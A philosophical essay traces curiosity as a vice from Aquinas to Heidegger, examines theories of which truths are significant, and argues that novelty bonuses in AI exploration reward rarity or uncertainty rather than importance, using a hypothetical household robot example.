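The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treats curiosity as a vice opposed to the virtue of studiousness, by which he means a keen application of the mind. In *Question 166 Studiousness*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he quotes Aristotle's remark that all people naturally desire to know. He classes studiousness under temperance because temperance keeps natural desires, such as those for food and sex, in bounds. But people are also inclined to avoid study because the body dislikes the trouble, so studiousness has to both restrain the desire to know and overcome the reluctance to work. Aquinas thinks the restraint is more essential, since laziness is only an obstacle to knowledge.

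In the same question, Aquinas distinguishes judging correctly what is true, which belongs to the intellectual virtues, from wanting to apply one's mind to the right things in the right way, which belongs to the moral virtues. In the dispute about whether John's fault in reading his neighbours' letters is intellectual or moral, Aquinas would call it moral, because it lies in what John wants, which can be vicious even if he reasons well.

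In *Question 167 Curiosity*, Aquinas begins by saying that knowledge of the truth is good in itself. It becomes bad only through something that comes with it, as when people take pride in what they know or use it to do wrong. The desire for knowledge can be wrong in more ways. One is to have a bad purpose, like those who study in order to be proud or in order to sin. Ross's Clement, who investigates scientific controversies to beat his rivals, is a clear modern case. The desire can also be disordered without any bad purpose, in four ways:

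1. A less useful study draws someone away from one that is their duty. The example, from Jerome, is priests who neglect the gospels to read stage plays and sing love songs.
2. Someone tries to learn from a source that it is unlawful to learn from, such as demons who are asked about the future.
3. Someone wants to know about created things without directing that knowledge to its proper end, the knowledge of God.
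4. Someone studies matters beyond their ability, and so easily falls into error.

Aquinas is more generous than Augustine. He says that the study of philosophy is lawful and commendable, and under the third fault, people may still study nature as long as they relate what they learn to God. He also answers a good objection, that if knowing the truth is good in itself, nobody can want too much of it. He replies that the highest human good is to know the highest truth, not just any truth, so a desire for lesser truths can be disordered. This reply depends on some ranking of truths, and Aquinas puts God at the top.

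Aquinas discusses knowledge gained through the senses in a separate article. Animals and people use their senses to avoid harm and find food, and people also use them to reach understanding. Using the senses for either purpose is virtuous in due measure. It is wrong when it serves no use and distracts from something useful, and here Aquinas quotes Augustine on the hare. It is also wrong when it is directed to something harmful, as when people inquire into others' conduct to disparage them. He says people may watch their neighbours to learn from a good example, or to correct a fault if charity and their position call for it, but not to look down on them, disparage them, or merely disturb them.

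So Aquinas judges this kind of inquiry mostly by its purpose. By the standards of this article John's reading is idle, but it is hard to say how it wrongs his neighbours. He despises nobody, and they aren't disturbed because they never find out. Plutarch's example of the uninvited physician explains how the reading wrongs them.

### How curiosity regained its good name

In the seventeenth century, people who wanted to expand knowledge of nature had to deal with this reputation, and Harrison says they could either distance their projects from curiosity or raise its moral standing. He considers Francis Bacon's proposals for renewing knowledge integral to curiosity's change from vice to virtue. Bacon wrote that "of knowledge there is no satiety". First Things' *Revolutionary Curiosity* quotes this line beside a similar one from Thomas Hobbes, who contrasted curiosity with carnal passion because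 curiosity never burns out. Religious arguments also helped. The chemist Robert Boyle held that nothing in nature was too mean or trivial to study, since God had made all of it. This is a religious reply to Augustine, because it makes the lizard as worthy of attention as anything else in creation. The change didn't come easily, and Jordan, in *Penultimate Curiosity in the Pre-Modern World*, notes that people who promoted new ways of gaining knowledge often felt a need to defend them.

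### Heidegger on curiosity that never stays

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger made the complaint again in 1927. His word for curiosity, *Neugier*, literally means a craving for the new. *Being and Time* gives curiosity three marks: curious people don't stay with the things around them, new possibilities keep distracting them, and they never dwell anywhere. They seek to know "just in order to have known". They learn from idle talk what they "must" have read and seen.

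McMullin (2025), in *Curiouser and Curiouser*, reads this as Heidegger's account of an epistemic vice and fills it out from his other writings. Curious people look away to the next thing as soon as they catch sight of something, and they call interesting whatever they can treat with indifference a moment later. McMullin connects this to Plutarch's busybody, who hungers for fresh calamities. Plutarch thought that some people pry because they can't bear to look at their own lives. Similarly, on McMullin's reading, people chase spectacle to avoid boredom and anxiety, the moods in which they would notice that nothing settles in advance who they must be.

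McMullin traces the vice largely to impatience, arrogance and fear, and says that virtuous curiosity needs patience, humility and courage instead. Patience is the easiest of these to defend. She takes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy the worry that a distractible person loses the ability to stick with a line of inquiry long enough to reach the truth. This worry applies whether or not restless people are running away from their own freedom, a claim that would be hard to establish. Someone might move from one novelty to another just because novelty is pleasant.

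Augustine blames people for wanting only to know, but the people Heidegger calls curious hardly want to know at all. Whitcomb compares curiosity to a hunger that knowledge satisfies, and by that standard these people aren't curious, because an answer only frees them to look elsewhere. That may be right about the English word, but an observer would struggle to tell them from curious people. Someone who asks a hundred good questions and drops each after the first answer will look very curious until the observer checks how long they spend on each one.

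It is also unclear whether Heidegger thought of curiosity as a vice. *Being and Time* presents curiosity and idle talk as part of "falling", a basic kind of being that belongs to everyday life. If everyone lives this way most of the time, curiosity isn't a bad trait that some people have and others lack. McMullin answers that people can cope with the underlying tendencies well or badly, and that vice is coping badly.

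### Five faults

These four authors describe at least five faults, which can occur separately.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Idleness | The knowledge serves nothing beyond having it | Augustine on the powers of nature; Heidegger on knowing in order to have known |
| Distraction | The inquiry takes the place of something better | Plutarch on the neglected farm; Augustine on interrupted prayer; Aquinas on priests who read plays |
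| Bad purpose | The inquirer wants the knowledge in order to do wrong or feel superior | Plutarch on malice; Aquinas on pride and on learning in order to sin |
| Overreach | The inquiry is beyond the inquirer's ability, or too dangerous | Aquinas on study that leads to error; Plutarch on tasting poison to learn its properties |
| Prying | The inquirer looks into what others are entitled to keep to themselves | Plutarch on letters, open doors and the uninvited physician |

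One person can have several of these faults at once. Plutarch's busybody is malicious and prying, and he neglects his own vines while he asks about his neighbour's. But in cases that modern philosophers discuss, each fault also appears without the others. The man who collects number plates is only idle, if he is at fault at all. Ross's academic, who drops every project for a newer idea, is distracted by questions that aren't idle. Clement asks good questions for a bad purpose. The inventor of perpetual motion machines overreaches. Kotsonis's snooping scientist only pries.

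Overreach is the most doubtful vice on the list. Students are always studying things a little beyond them, and Ptolemy's astronomy was beyond anyone in his day. Attempting something hard seems blameworthy only when the person is careless about the risk of error or harm.

Bad purpose isn't really a fault of curiosity, since a burglar has a bad purpose whether he is studying locks or buying a ladder. It still belongs on the list because a person's reason for wanting to know something affects what they look for and when they stop. For example, someone who wants to disparage a neighbour will remember the neighbour's quarrels and ignore happier events, such as a wedding.

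### Whether the vice is dead

Manson sets out the objection that these writers' complaints no longer apply for readers who don't share their religion. If God is the only proper source of valuable knowledge, looking for it elsewhere is disrespectful. If God has forbidden some knowledge, seeking it is disobedient, as it was when Eve did so. If God requires faith without evidence, looking for evidence undermines trust. People who reject these premises have no reason to accept the conclusions. Curiosity would then be an obsolete vice, as a lack of piety is for people who don't believe there is anyone to be pious towards.

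The objection does defeat some of the old charges. Without the theology, nothing is wrong with studying nature for its own sake, and the charge of consulting demons no longer applies. The nearest secular equivalent to consulting demons might be learning from someone who stole the information, but that analogy would need its own argument.

Manson replies that most of the criticism doesn't depend on Christian doctrine. Plutarch wasn't a Christian, and the Christian writers borrowed a good deal from Platonists of his period. Manson judges inquiries by their content, process, purpose and context, and he finds present-day cases for each of the old complaints. He imagines a gifted scientist, Mary, who wants to understand colour perception but spends most of her waking hours reading celebrity magazines. She has the same failing as Jerome's priests, and it can be described without mentioning God.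 *Studiositas and Curiositas* (Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, 2022) likewise applies Aquinas's two terms to academic research.

The reply works best for prying. Plutarch objects to it because people reasonably want to keep some things to themselves and because friends lose trust when one of them snoops, and both reasons still hold. The objection to distraction also holds, as long as there is something the person ought to be doing, or wants more to do. The objections to bad purpose and reckless overreach require only ordinary morality and some prudence.

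Idleness is a much harder case. Manson grants that learning about celebrities is less worthy than some kinds of science, but he doesn't think it is worthless, and he says a balanced life has room for it. If Mary read her magazines only in the evenings, to relax, few people would think she did anything wrong. Augustine and Aquinas could criticize her even then, because they ranked all knowledge by whether it led to God. A secular critic who calls Mary's reading less worthy than her science needs another reason why one truth is more worth knowing than another. Boyle's reply to Augustine and Aquinas was that nothing is too trivial to study, because God made everything. Without that premise, someone who thinks all truths are equally worth knowing has to argue for it too.

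## What makes a truth or a question significant

Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree that some truths are more worth knowing than others, and they have used this to argue that truth can't be the only thing inquirers want.

### The trivial-truths argument

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) sets out the argument before attacking it, using the example of an inquirer who must choose between two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two particular grains of sand. Behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity.

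1. If inquiry aimed only at truth, the inquirer would have no reason to prefer either door, since both hide a truth.
2. Any sensible inquirer would prefer the stars.
3. So inquiry aims at something besides truth, such as significance.

Hardly anyone denies that some truths are more worth knowing than others. Michael DePaul compares the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and what is passing through your mind. He suspects that most of us would call the scientific set better as knowledge, whatever its practical uses. William Alston similarly points out that if our only goal were to pile up truths, we could do no better than to memorize telephone directories. Alvin Goldman's examples of trivial truths include the 323rd entry in the directory for Wichita, Kansas, and the full name of the composer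 Domenico Scarlatti's maternal grandmother.

Susan Haack adds that truth and importance are in tension, because truths are much easier to find if they can be trivial. So someone who cared only about how many truths they knew would have a reason to prefer trivial ones.

### Whether trivial truths are worth anything

The argument requires only that knowledge about the sand be worth less than knowledge about the stars. Some philosophers go further and think knowledge about the sand is worth nothing. Grimm thinks it ridiculous to say that someone who turns down an evening memorizing the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich their mind. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch hold that learning any truth is good to some degree, and that we pass over trivial truths only because our time is short and other things matter more. Grimm replies that immortality would be a dreary prospect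 if an immortal would eventually find it worthwhile to count the motes of dust on a desk.

Grimm also explains how we can want some truths for their own sake and have no interest in others. He wants to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, not to prepare for a class or impress friends. This doesn't mean he values reading as such, since he has no wish to read the fine print in a Sears catalogue. He wants to read the novel because it is funny and poignant. Similarly, someone can want to know how stars form both for its own sake and because of what the question is about.

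Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, argues that truths can have value for people who aren't curious about them. In his example, one person knows every truth unconnected to his curiosity and another knows none of them, and the first is surely better off as a knower. The example supports Whitcomb's claim, but it doesn't show that trivial truths have value, though it seems to favour Kvanvig and Lynch. If the two people are incurious about medicine, for instance, the truths in question include all of medicine.

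Whether trivial truths have a little value or none makes little difference when we choose between questions, since time spent counting sand could be spent studying the stars either way. It matters more when we judge answers. Goldman and Alston hold that a belief should be evaluated by how well it serves whatever is valuable in knowledge, and they restrict that value to truths on topics of interest. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, imagines someone who carelessly counts the motes on a desk and concludes that there are eighteen. We would call that belief poorly supported. But if truths about dust have no value, a belief about dust can't serve or fail to serve anything valuable, so the criticism would be out of place. The case suggests that we need one standard for whether a question is worth asking and another for whether an answer is well supported.

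### Treanor's reply

Treanor disputes the first step, which assumes that the two doors hide the same amount of truth. He imagines that one door hides the truth that Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. An inquirer who wanted only truth would choose the second door, because the two sentences are equally true but someone who knows the second sentence knows more.

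Treanor argues that the word "and" is a poor guide to how many truths a sentence contains. This is a reply to a possible objection that the example is a trick, because the second door now hides two truths joined by "and", while the sand and the stars are one truth each. The sentence about stars also implies that stars form, that they form from clouds, and that the clouds have collapsed. You could rewrite the sentence about sand as "x is a grain of sand, y is a grain of sand, and x is so many millimetres from y", which makes three truths, or five if you add that x and y exist.

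Restricting the argument to grammatically simple sentences doesn't help. When Bertrand Russell was asked whether "Socrates is dead" states a positive or a negative fact, he said that it combines the statements "Socrates was alive" and "Socrates is not alive." Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle around and counting the swigs. Counting sentences is even less accurate, because the biggest swig is at most about ten times the smallest, while there is almost no limit to how much a sentence can compress.

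So the inquirer who picks the stars may simply want more truth. Treanor claims only that nobody has given a reason to think the two truths are equal in amount, and that the argument fails without one, even if its conclusion is right.

Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* examines what "more truth" could mean. Treanor compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a ruined castle at Dirleton, in Scotland. If everything in both is true, the encyclopedia obviously contains more truth. The number of sentences can't explain this, since a publisher could print the whole encyclopedia as one enormous sentence. Counting words fails for a similar reason. Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped to break every statement down into atomic truths that could be counted, but Treanor thinks it wildly speculative that ordinary language has such a foundation. The pamphlet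 says that the castle is made of sandstone, for instance, but it doesn't contain the full truth about what sandstone is.

Even if there were atomic truths, counting them wouldn't always measure how much truth there is. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopedia does, yet both leave out infinitely many truths, and presumably the same number.

Treanor draws a parallel with David Vander Laan's argument about how similar two possible worlds are. Suppose two worlds differ about whether a certain grain of sand is on a certain beach. For any statement Q that is true in both, "if Q, the grain is on the beach" is true in one world and false in the other. The worlds therefore differ on at least as many statements as there are truths they share. By this count, two worlds that differ by one grain of sand are as unlike as two worlds with almost nothing in common.

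Treanor also considers measuring truth by how much more a person can do after learning it. He rejects this because counting abilities is as hard as counting truths. He offers no theory about what an amount of truth is.

Treanor seems to be right about sentences, which undermines the comparison between one fact about sand and one about stars. It affects Alston's example less. A telephone directory for a large country seems to contain far more truth than the pamphlet, in the same obvious way that the encyclopedia does, yet most people would still rather learn the pamphlet. Treanor could concede that they want something besides truth, or he could insist that the directory contains less truth than it seems to. The second answer would require a way to measure the amount of truth, and the directory would presumably contain more if the measure were bits, the obvious candidate.

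### Significance as what satisfies curiosity

If significance isn't quantity, a theory has to explain what it is. Goldman and Alston limit the goal of inquiry to truths on topics "of interest", or as Alston puts it, "of interest or importance to us". In *What Is Interesting?*, Grimm (2011) points out that this lets trivial truths back in. The 323rd number in the Wichita directory is of interest to anyone who wants to phone that person, and memorizing the whole book would be of interest if a maniac threatened to kill you unless you got the numbers right. Goldman and Alston need a way to distinguish interesting topics from topics that someone has a reason to look up.

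Curiosity might explain what makes a truth significant. On the simplest theory of this kind, a truth is significant for you if it answers a question you are curious about now. Whitcomb objects that curiosity usually ends once we know the answer. If you wonder whether it froze last night and find out that it did, you stop wondering. The theory then implies that nearly everything we know is trivial, because we are no longer curious about it.

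Two repairs to this view have problems. One counts past as well as present curiosity, but then we have to decide how far back to go and how to add up curiosities that grew or faded. The other counts what you would be curious about if you knew all the empirical facts, but then you would have no factual questions left, so every fact would be trivial.

Goldman's version, the most developed, distinguishes three kinds of curiosity. Someone who looks at a dinosaur skeleton and wonders why the dinosaurs died out has occurrent curiosity. Someone who isn't thinking about dinosaurs, but would wonder if the question came up, has dispositional curiosity. Someone who has never heard of dinosaurs, but would acquire that disposition after learning certain facts, has extended curiosity. For Goldman, a true belief gets its value by satisfying any of the three, so his account covers many questions that people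 haven't yet thought to ask.

Whitcomb's counterexample is a group he calls tenacious believers, religious people so settled in their faith that learning more would never make them curious about whether God exists. If their belief is true, it surely has value, but it satisfies none of Goldman's three kinds of curiosity. The same example works against a curiosity-based theory of significance, because it would be odd if the existence of God were a trivial question for those who care about it most. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* (2012) discusses a different complaint, that Goldman's theory isn't really about the value of knowledge, since its verdicts depend partly on our other interests.

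People can also be curious about questions that don't deserve it. Grimm imagines hearing a familiar song and being unable to remember who sang it. You might drop everything to find out, but it would be a mistake to call the question interesting. He thinks you are bothered only by a gap in your information.

### Curiosity and relevance

Whitcomb thinks the most promising way to base significance on curiosity is Philip Kitcher's, which adds relevance. On this account, a truth is significant for someone if it answers a question they are curious about, or if it is relevant to an answer to such a question. Suppose you are curious how a seed, with water, soil and sunlight, turns into a plant. Part of the answer is that genes play a central role in development, so this truth is significant. The truth that strands of DNA encode genes is relevant to that one, so it inherits some significance. Many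 further truths are relevant to the one about DNA, so a little curiosity about seeds makes a vast number of technical facts significant.

A truth can be significant to people who would find it tedious, as long as it bears on something they want to know. This is why a dull measurement in a laboratory can matter when an equally dull measurement on a beach doesn't. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2010) describes the diagrams that Kitcher calls significance graphs, which show which questions are significant and why.

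As Whitcomb says, the theory needs an account of relevance. If any connection counts, significance will spread to everything. The composition of sand, for example, is relevant to the history of rocks, which is relevant to the soil in which the seed grows. If only strong connections count, the theory needs a threshold for how strong they must be. The objection about satisfied curiosity also seems to apply. A botanist who understood how seeds grow into plants would stop wondering about it, and then genes and DNA would lose the significance they inherited from that question. Kitcher could reply that big questions never get a complete answer, so the botanist's curiosity continues while she learns the parts. This reply is plausible for botany, but less so for a small question with a complete answer.

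### Significance as a part of human flourishing

Whitcomb also mentions theories that base significance on something other than curiosity. Baril bases it on human flourishing, or living well as a human being. She doesn't claim to explain every kind of significance, and sees no reason to expect a single theory to do so. Knowing where your keys are matters because you need them, and knowing a scientific theory matters partly because it improves your picture of nature. A belief about loneliness may have neither benefit and still seem important. Baril argues that some beliefs, unlike a belief about a stranger's phone number, are worth having as ends in themselves because having them is part of a good human life.

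On this theory, a belief is significant because of its place in human lives generally, so a person with no interest in the subject may still be missing something. Some beliefs also matter more in one kind of life than in another. A doctor may have reason to seek insights that a swimming instructor can do without, although the instructor should recognize their value to the doctor.

People disagree about what a good life contains, which is a problem for this theory. Baril thinks that flourishing people recognize what is really valuable, so flourishing is more than a pleasant state of mind. But then we may need to know which beliefs are valuable before we can tell who is flourishing. The theory works best where we already agree that a life is going badly for lack of some understanding, as with someone who can't see why their friends have left them.

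### Grimm on interesting questions

Grimm tries to find what interesting topics have in common, starting from three questions that seem interesting in themselves: what is there, how does it work, and how did it get to be that way?

Grimm thinks that when people ask "what is there?", they want to know which kinds of things there are, such as elementary particles, chemical elements and species. Taken literally, the question would also cover the grains of sand in a patch of the Sahara, but a random patch of desert isn't a kind of thing, so its properties don't interest us. Fireflies, water bugs and polar bears fascinate people because they seem to break the rules for their kind, by lighting up, walking on water or living where almost nothing else can. Grimm thinks this is also why novelty is interesting, since something new may mean that we have misunderstood nature. Isolated novelties don't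 have this effect. The number of redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, is a dull fact. If it equalled the number of blondes and brunettes combined, we would want to know why, but he says we would be interested in the broken pattern and not in the number.

The question "How does it work?" applies to zippers as well as laws of nature. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration describes how each of the three quantities changes with the others. The question "How did it get to be that way?" is about how the present depends on the past. Grimm wonders whether that question is interesting for just any object, such as a particular saucer of mud. He concludes that dependence, meaning how the parts of a system rely on and affect one another, connects the three questions.

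He then adds a fourth question, "How should I live?", which can make some gossip significant. The philosopher Jason Baehr calls beliefs about celebrities "epistemic rubbish", but Grimm thinks a mild interest in them is legitimate because most people are drawn to money and fame, and celebrities' divorces and stays in rehab are evidence about whether those things make people happy. Repeated stories of this kind become tiresome because we have already learned the lesson.

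Finally, Grimm argues that the fourth question explains the other three. We want to live well, and we can't bring about the life we want without knowing how the world works. On his view, topics are interesting because of some special connection to our well-being. He admits that this threatens the distinction he used to set up the problem, between what matters intellectually and what matters practically, and he treats that result as a discovery.

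This last step is the weakest. Grimm's own counterexample is a child who becomes fascinated by solar eclipses, with no thought of controlling anything. He suggests that our interest in how things work has outgrown its practical origins, as a habit of saving useful objects may grow into stamp collecting. Alternatively, he suggests that using one's mind well is part of the best life, which is close to Baril's view. He also admits that he can't explain well why the question of where your next meal is coming from isn't interesting, even though it matters enormously to your well-being.

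His earlier idea about dependence handles both cases better. Eclipses show how the sun, moon and earth are related, while you learn almost nothing about how things depend on each other from the location of lunch. The celebrities fit too, since we learn from them, if we learn anything, how happiness depends on money and fame. So a question may be interesting because it concerns dependence, and well-being may explain why some interesting questions are also urgent. This would leave out loneliness, if what matters about loneliness is knowing what it is like.

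Grimm thinks that whether a topic is interesting is objective, but whether a thing is interesting varies from person to person. Someone who doesn't care how they should live is missing something, but someone bored by fireflies may not be, especially if they come from a place where nearly every animal glows. He isn't sure how to classify the Big Bang, which is both an event and a topic.

### Hume on difficulty, importance and the neighbours

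The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, noticed that truth alone doesn't please us. We can be as sure that two bodies are equal from measuring them with compasses as from a geometrical proof, but only the proof gives much pleasure. A long sum bores us, even though it is as certain as a profound piece of algebra.

Hume thinks that a truth has to be difficult to discover before it pleases us, because the pleasure comes mainly from exercising the mind. The truth also has to have some importance, which is why few mathematicians bother to invent algebra problems, though they could do so forever. He finds it puzzling that some philosophers ruin their health in search of truths they think useful to the world, though their conduct shows that they care nothing for it. They would lose interest if they were convinced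 that their discoveries had no consequences.

Hume's solution is that importance can affect us through imagination alone. A stranger inspecting a city's fortifications enjoys seeing how well they would protect the inhabitants, even if he hates those people. Importance adds little pleasure of its own, but without it we can't keep our attention on the search. Hume compares this to hunting. A rich man who doesn't need the meat enjoys hunting partridges, but he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because nobody eats them. Likewise, gamblers want the game and the winnings together and would refuse either alone.

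If Hume is right, people will drop a question when they learn that nothing depends on the answer. This fits mathematicians better than it fits quiz players, who want answers they know are useless. But Hume also describes a second kind of curiosity, the insatiable desire some people have to know their neighbours' business, though it doesn't affect them and they learn it only by hearsay, which takes no thought. He explains this by the discomfort of doubt. When we are uncertain about an idea that is vivid and close to us, the mind keeps moving from one possibility to another, and we want it to stop. That would also explain Grimm's example of the forgotten singer.

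As evidence for his explanation, Hume observes that a stranger who has just arrived in a town may not care at all about the inhabitants' adventures, but after living there for some time becomes as curious about them as the natives are. Grimm's view has trouble explaining this, because the inhabitants' successes and failures would teach the stranger just as much about how to live on his first day. Familiarity seems to matter more than instruction. It may also explain interest in celebrities, since their followers have often been reading about them for years. Grimm can accept some of this, because he claims only that a wish to learn how to live is part of the reason we find other people's stories interesting.

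Plutarch thought busybodies were malicious. Hume doesn't condemn them, and on his account a person could develop the same habits just by living next door to someone. Proximity alone can produce curiosity about a neighbour, so the strength of that curiosity is a poor guide to whether the answer matters.

### The circle

Ross requires virtuously curious people to be discerning, so some questions must deserve their curiosity less than others. But if curiosity is what makes a question significant, nobody can use significance to criticize curiosity. A man who writes down number plates is intensely curious about the next one, so it would be significant for him and he would be making no mistake. The same would be true of anyone who was curious about anything.

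Under Kitcher's theory, we can criticize a student who wants to know why the Weimar Republic suffered hyperinflation but spends all her time memorizing the dates of its elections, because those dates don't bear on what she wants to know. But if she is curious about the dates themselves, the theory gives no reason to object.

On Goldman's extended notion of curiosity, someone who has never heard of plate tectonics is missing something if learning a little would make them curious. But the theory can't identify excessive curiosity about trivial things, because it counts even a trivial question as significant to anyone already curious about it.

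Significance could also depend on what people in general are curious about. We could then criticize the collector of number plates, whose interest few people share. But we would have to criticize a specialist in molecular biology much more than a reader of celebrity magazines, and we could not criticize a large enough group even if all its members spent their lives on gossip.

Magnus finds a related limit in Kitcher's proposal for science policy, which says that a well-ordered science would pursue the questions people would choose after ideal deliberation. Magnus argues that this account has to rely on our curiosity about some questions, and that ideal deliberation therefore doesn't yield a precise agenda for basic research, although it may still draw attention to what is wrong with current arrangements.

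An account based on curiosity can avoid this problem by calling a question significant if people *ought* to be curious about it. Questions about number plates then aren't significant, however curious the man is. But the account now needs a reason why people ought to be curious about one thing and not another, and curiosity can't be that reason. If we ought to be curious about how seeds grow because the answer shows how living things depend on one another, then that dependence makes the question significant. If the reason is that the knowledge is part of a good life, then flourishing makes it significant. Either way, the question would be just as significant if nobody were curious about it.

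Curiosity could still be evidence of significance, since people curious about seeds, tides and eclipses have often found general truths by following it. But if Hume is right that doubt and familiarity are enough to arouse curiosity, it will also make people wonder about forgotten singers and the neighbours' quarrels, so they will need another standard to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

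## Whether novelty bonuses respond to significance

People can be desperate to remember who sang a song, so the strength of their curiosity is a poor guide to how much the answer matters. A novelty bonus is also a poor guide, for the simpler reason that the program doesn't use importance to calculate it.

### The indifference argument

1. A program calculates a novelty bonus from the number of times an agent has visited a state, or from the agent's model of its environment (its predictions and its uncertainty).
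2. Two facts can swap importance while the visit counts, the predictions and the uncertainty all stay the same.
3. So the bonus for learning each fact would stay the same after the swap.
4. So a bonus can favour important facts over trivial ones only where importance happens to go with rarity, surprise or uncertainty.

Suppose an agent can look under either of two cups. One hides a coin, lying heads or tails up, and the other hides a note saying whether the town's water is safe to drink. The agent has looked under neither, and for each cup it considers the two possible outcomes equally likely. Looking under either cup earns the same bonus, whether the bonus is for a first visit or for the one bit of information gained. Now suppose instead that a child wrote the note as a game, and that an engineer placed the coin heads or tails up to signal whether the water is safe. The important information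 is now under the other cup, but the bonuses are unchanged.

A recent theorem supports the argument. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2025), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, asked what form a bonus can take if it depends only on the agent's information about its environment and not on how the agent represents that information. Renumbering the rooms of a maze, for example, should leave the bonus for each room unchanged. They proved that any such bonus must be a strictly concave function of 1/p(s), where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. In other words, rarer states earn more, but each equal step up in 1/p(s) adds less than the one before. They then required a principled way of trading exploration against reward, which narrowed the candidates to a family with one adjustable number, α:

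I(s) = 4/(1 − α²) · (p(s)^(−(α+1)/2) − 1)

When α is 0, this is the square-root rule for visit counts, apart from a constant. As α approaches −1, it becomes the logarithm of 1/p(s), whose average over all states is the entropy of the agent's visits. A state where the agent spends 1% of its time earns a bonus of 36 when α is 0 and about 4.6 as α approaches −1, while a state where it spends 25% earns 4 and about 1.4. α controls how steeply the bonus rises with rarity, but no value of α makes the bonus depend on what the agent finds in the state.

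The theorem leaves open whether an exploration reward can include importance, since a designer can drop its starting requirement. But Nedergaard and Morales Araya regard that requirement as the ideal, and a bonus that meets it will not depend on content.

Baldassarre gives a less formal reason for expecting this. Extrinsic motivations measure material resources, such as food, or how well a robot is meeting its user's goals. Epistemic motivations, as he calls them, measure levels of knowledge, or changes in them, in other parts of the agent's brain or controller. He puts visit counting in a separate class, because a counter doesn't measure how well the agent has learned anything. Epistemic motivations and visit counts both measure something about the agent, whereas the danger of bad water depends on the water and the people who drink it.

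### A carpet, a diary and a medical test

A hypothetical household robot can look at one thing at a time: a carpet it has never seen, a neighbour's diary, or its owner's medical test result, which the owner would like it to read. Its model has 16 equally likely patterns for the carpet and 8 equally likely contents for the diary. It puts the chance that the owner is ill at 10%, and the test is always right.

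| What the robot looks at | Possible contents | Information gain | Average squared prediction error | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 16, equally likely | 4 bits | 0.94 | β |
| Diary | 8, equally likely | 3 bits | 0.88 | β |
| Medical test | Ill (10%) or healthy (90%) | 0.469 bits | 0.18 | β |

The carpet carries 4 bits of information because it takes four yes-or-no questions to pick out one of 16 patterns. The test carries only 0.469 bits (0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9)) because the robot already expects the owner to be healthy and is usually right. The prediction errors are for a robot that writes each outcome as a list, with a 1 in the place of the true content and 0 everywhere else, and uses the probabilities as its forecast. The bonus is half of each error.

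A counting bonus gives the robot no reason to prefer any of the three. The other two bonuses send it to the carpet first, then the diary, then the test. The robot would have to read eight or nine people's test results to gain as many bits as it gets from one carpet.

The average bonus for the test is 0.469 bits whether the disease is mild or deadly. Even bad news yields only about 3.3 bits, less than the robot gets from any carpet pattern. If the deadly disease has only a 1% chance, the average bonus falls to about 0.08 bits, although many people would be more anxious to have the test. The diary likewise yields 3 bits whether or not the neighbour has agreed to let anyone read it.

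### When novelty and importance go together

Novelty and importance often go together, which is consistent with the argument. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, explains why this might be so for animals. Food and other rewards are rare among the many sensory signals animals receive, but much of what they can observe is systematically connected with those rewards. An animal that enjoys learning will therefore learn many things that later prove useful.

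Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes a 1988 experiment that seems to bear this out. Some rats grew up in plain cages, and others in cages with wooden toys, sections of tunnel and metal enclosures. The researchers then put them in an arena and chased them with a noisy remote-controlled car. The way out was under a box that a rat could enter only from the top. All the rats explored, but only those from the furnished cages escaped within three minutes. Playing with apparently useless objects seems to have helped them climb into the box. But the plain cages offered less to explore, and the experimenters had chosen objects that taught something about handling solid materials. The result suggests that the value of curiosity depends a good deal on its surroundings.

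The same appetite also leads animals and people to things that are no use to them. Nagel reports that rhesus monkeys will give up some juice to learn the outcome of a gamble when the information can't help them. In another experiment, people waited in a room with pens marked by coloured stickers. Pens with red stickers gave a mild electric shock, those with green stickers were harmless, and those with yellow stickers might do either. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones combined.

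A novelty bonus may imitate state curiosity fairly well, since state curiosity in people also rises with uncertainty. If some people are discerning, something besides uncertainty must also regulate their curiosity. Nagel quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that people appraise curiosity against their long-standing interests and values, and practical inquiries against their current goals. If he is right, human curiosity includes a check that novelty bonuses lack. That check can't be very strict, though, since clicking the yellow pens seems to serve no long-standing interest.

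Some bonuses match importance better than others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) warns that novelty means unpredictability and uncertainty, and that uncertainty isn't necessarily useful. It cites work in cognitive science suggesting that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a similar shift in the design of curiosity rewards, from rewarding what surprises an agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand.

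A bonus for learning progress is an improvement because it doesn't reward trivia that an agent can't learn to predict, but it still rewards trivia that the agent can master. It would give an agent no reason to write down number plates for thirty years, because the agent would never get better at predicting the next one. It would still reward the robot for looking at the carpet, since one look takes the robot's uncertainty about it from 4 bits to zero, which is faster progress than the medical test allows.

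### Whether bits measure the amount of truth

Someone could use Treanor's reply to the trivial-truths argument to defend information gain. If people who want important truths simply want more truth, a measure of quantity might track significance, and bits are the best-developed measure of quantity.

Treanor doesn't propose a measure, but his objection to counting sentences also applies to counting bits. A good measure should stay the same as long as the content does, but the number of bits depends on how far a particular reader's uncertainty falls, over a list of possibilities that somebody drew up beforehand. The diary contains the same truths whoever opens it, yet it gives three bits to the robot and none to the neighbour's sister, who has already read it.

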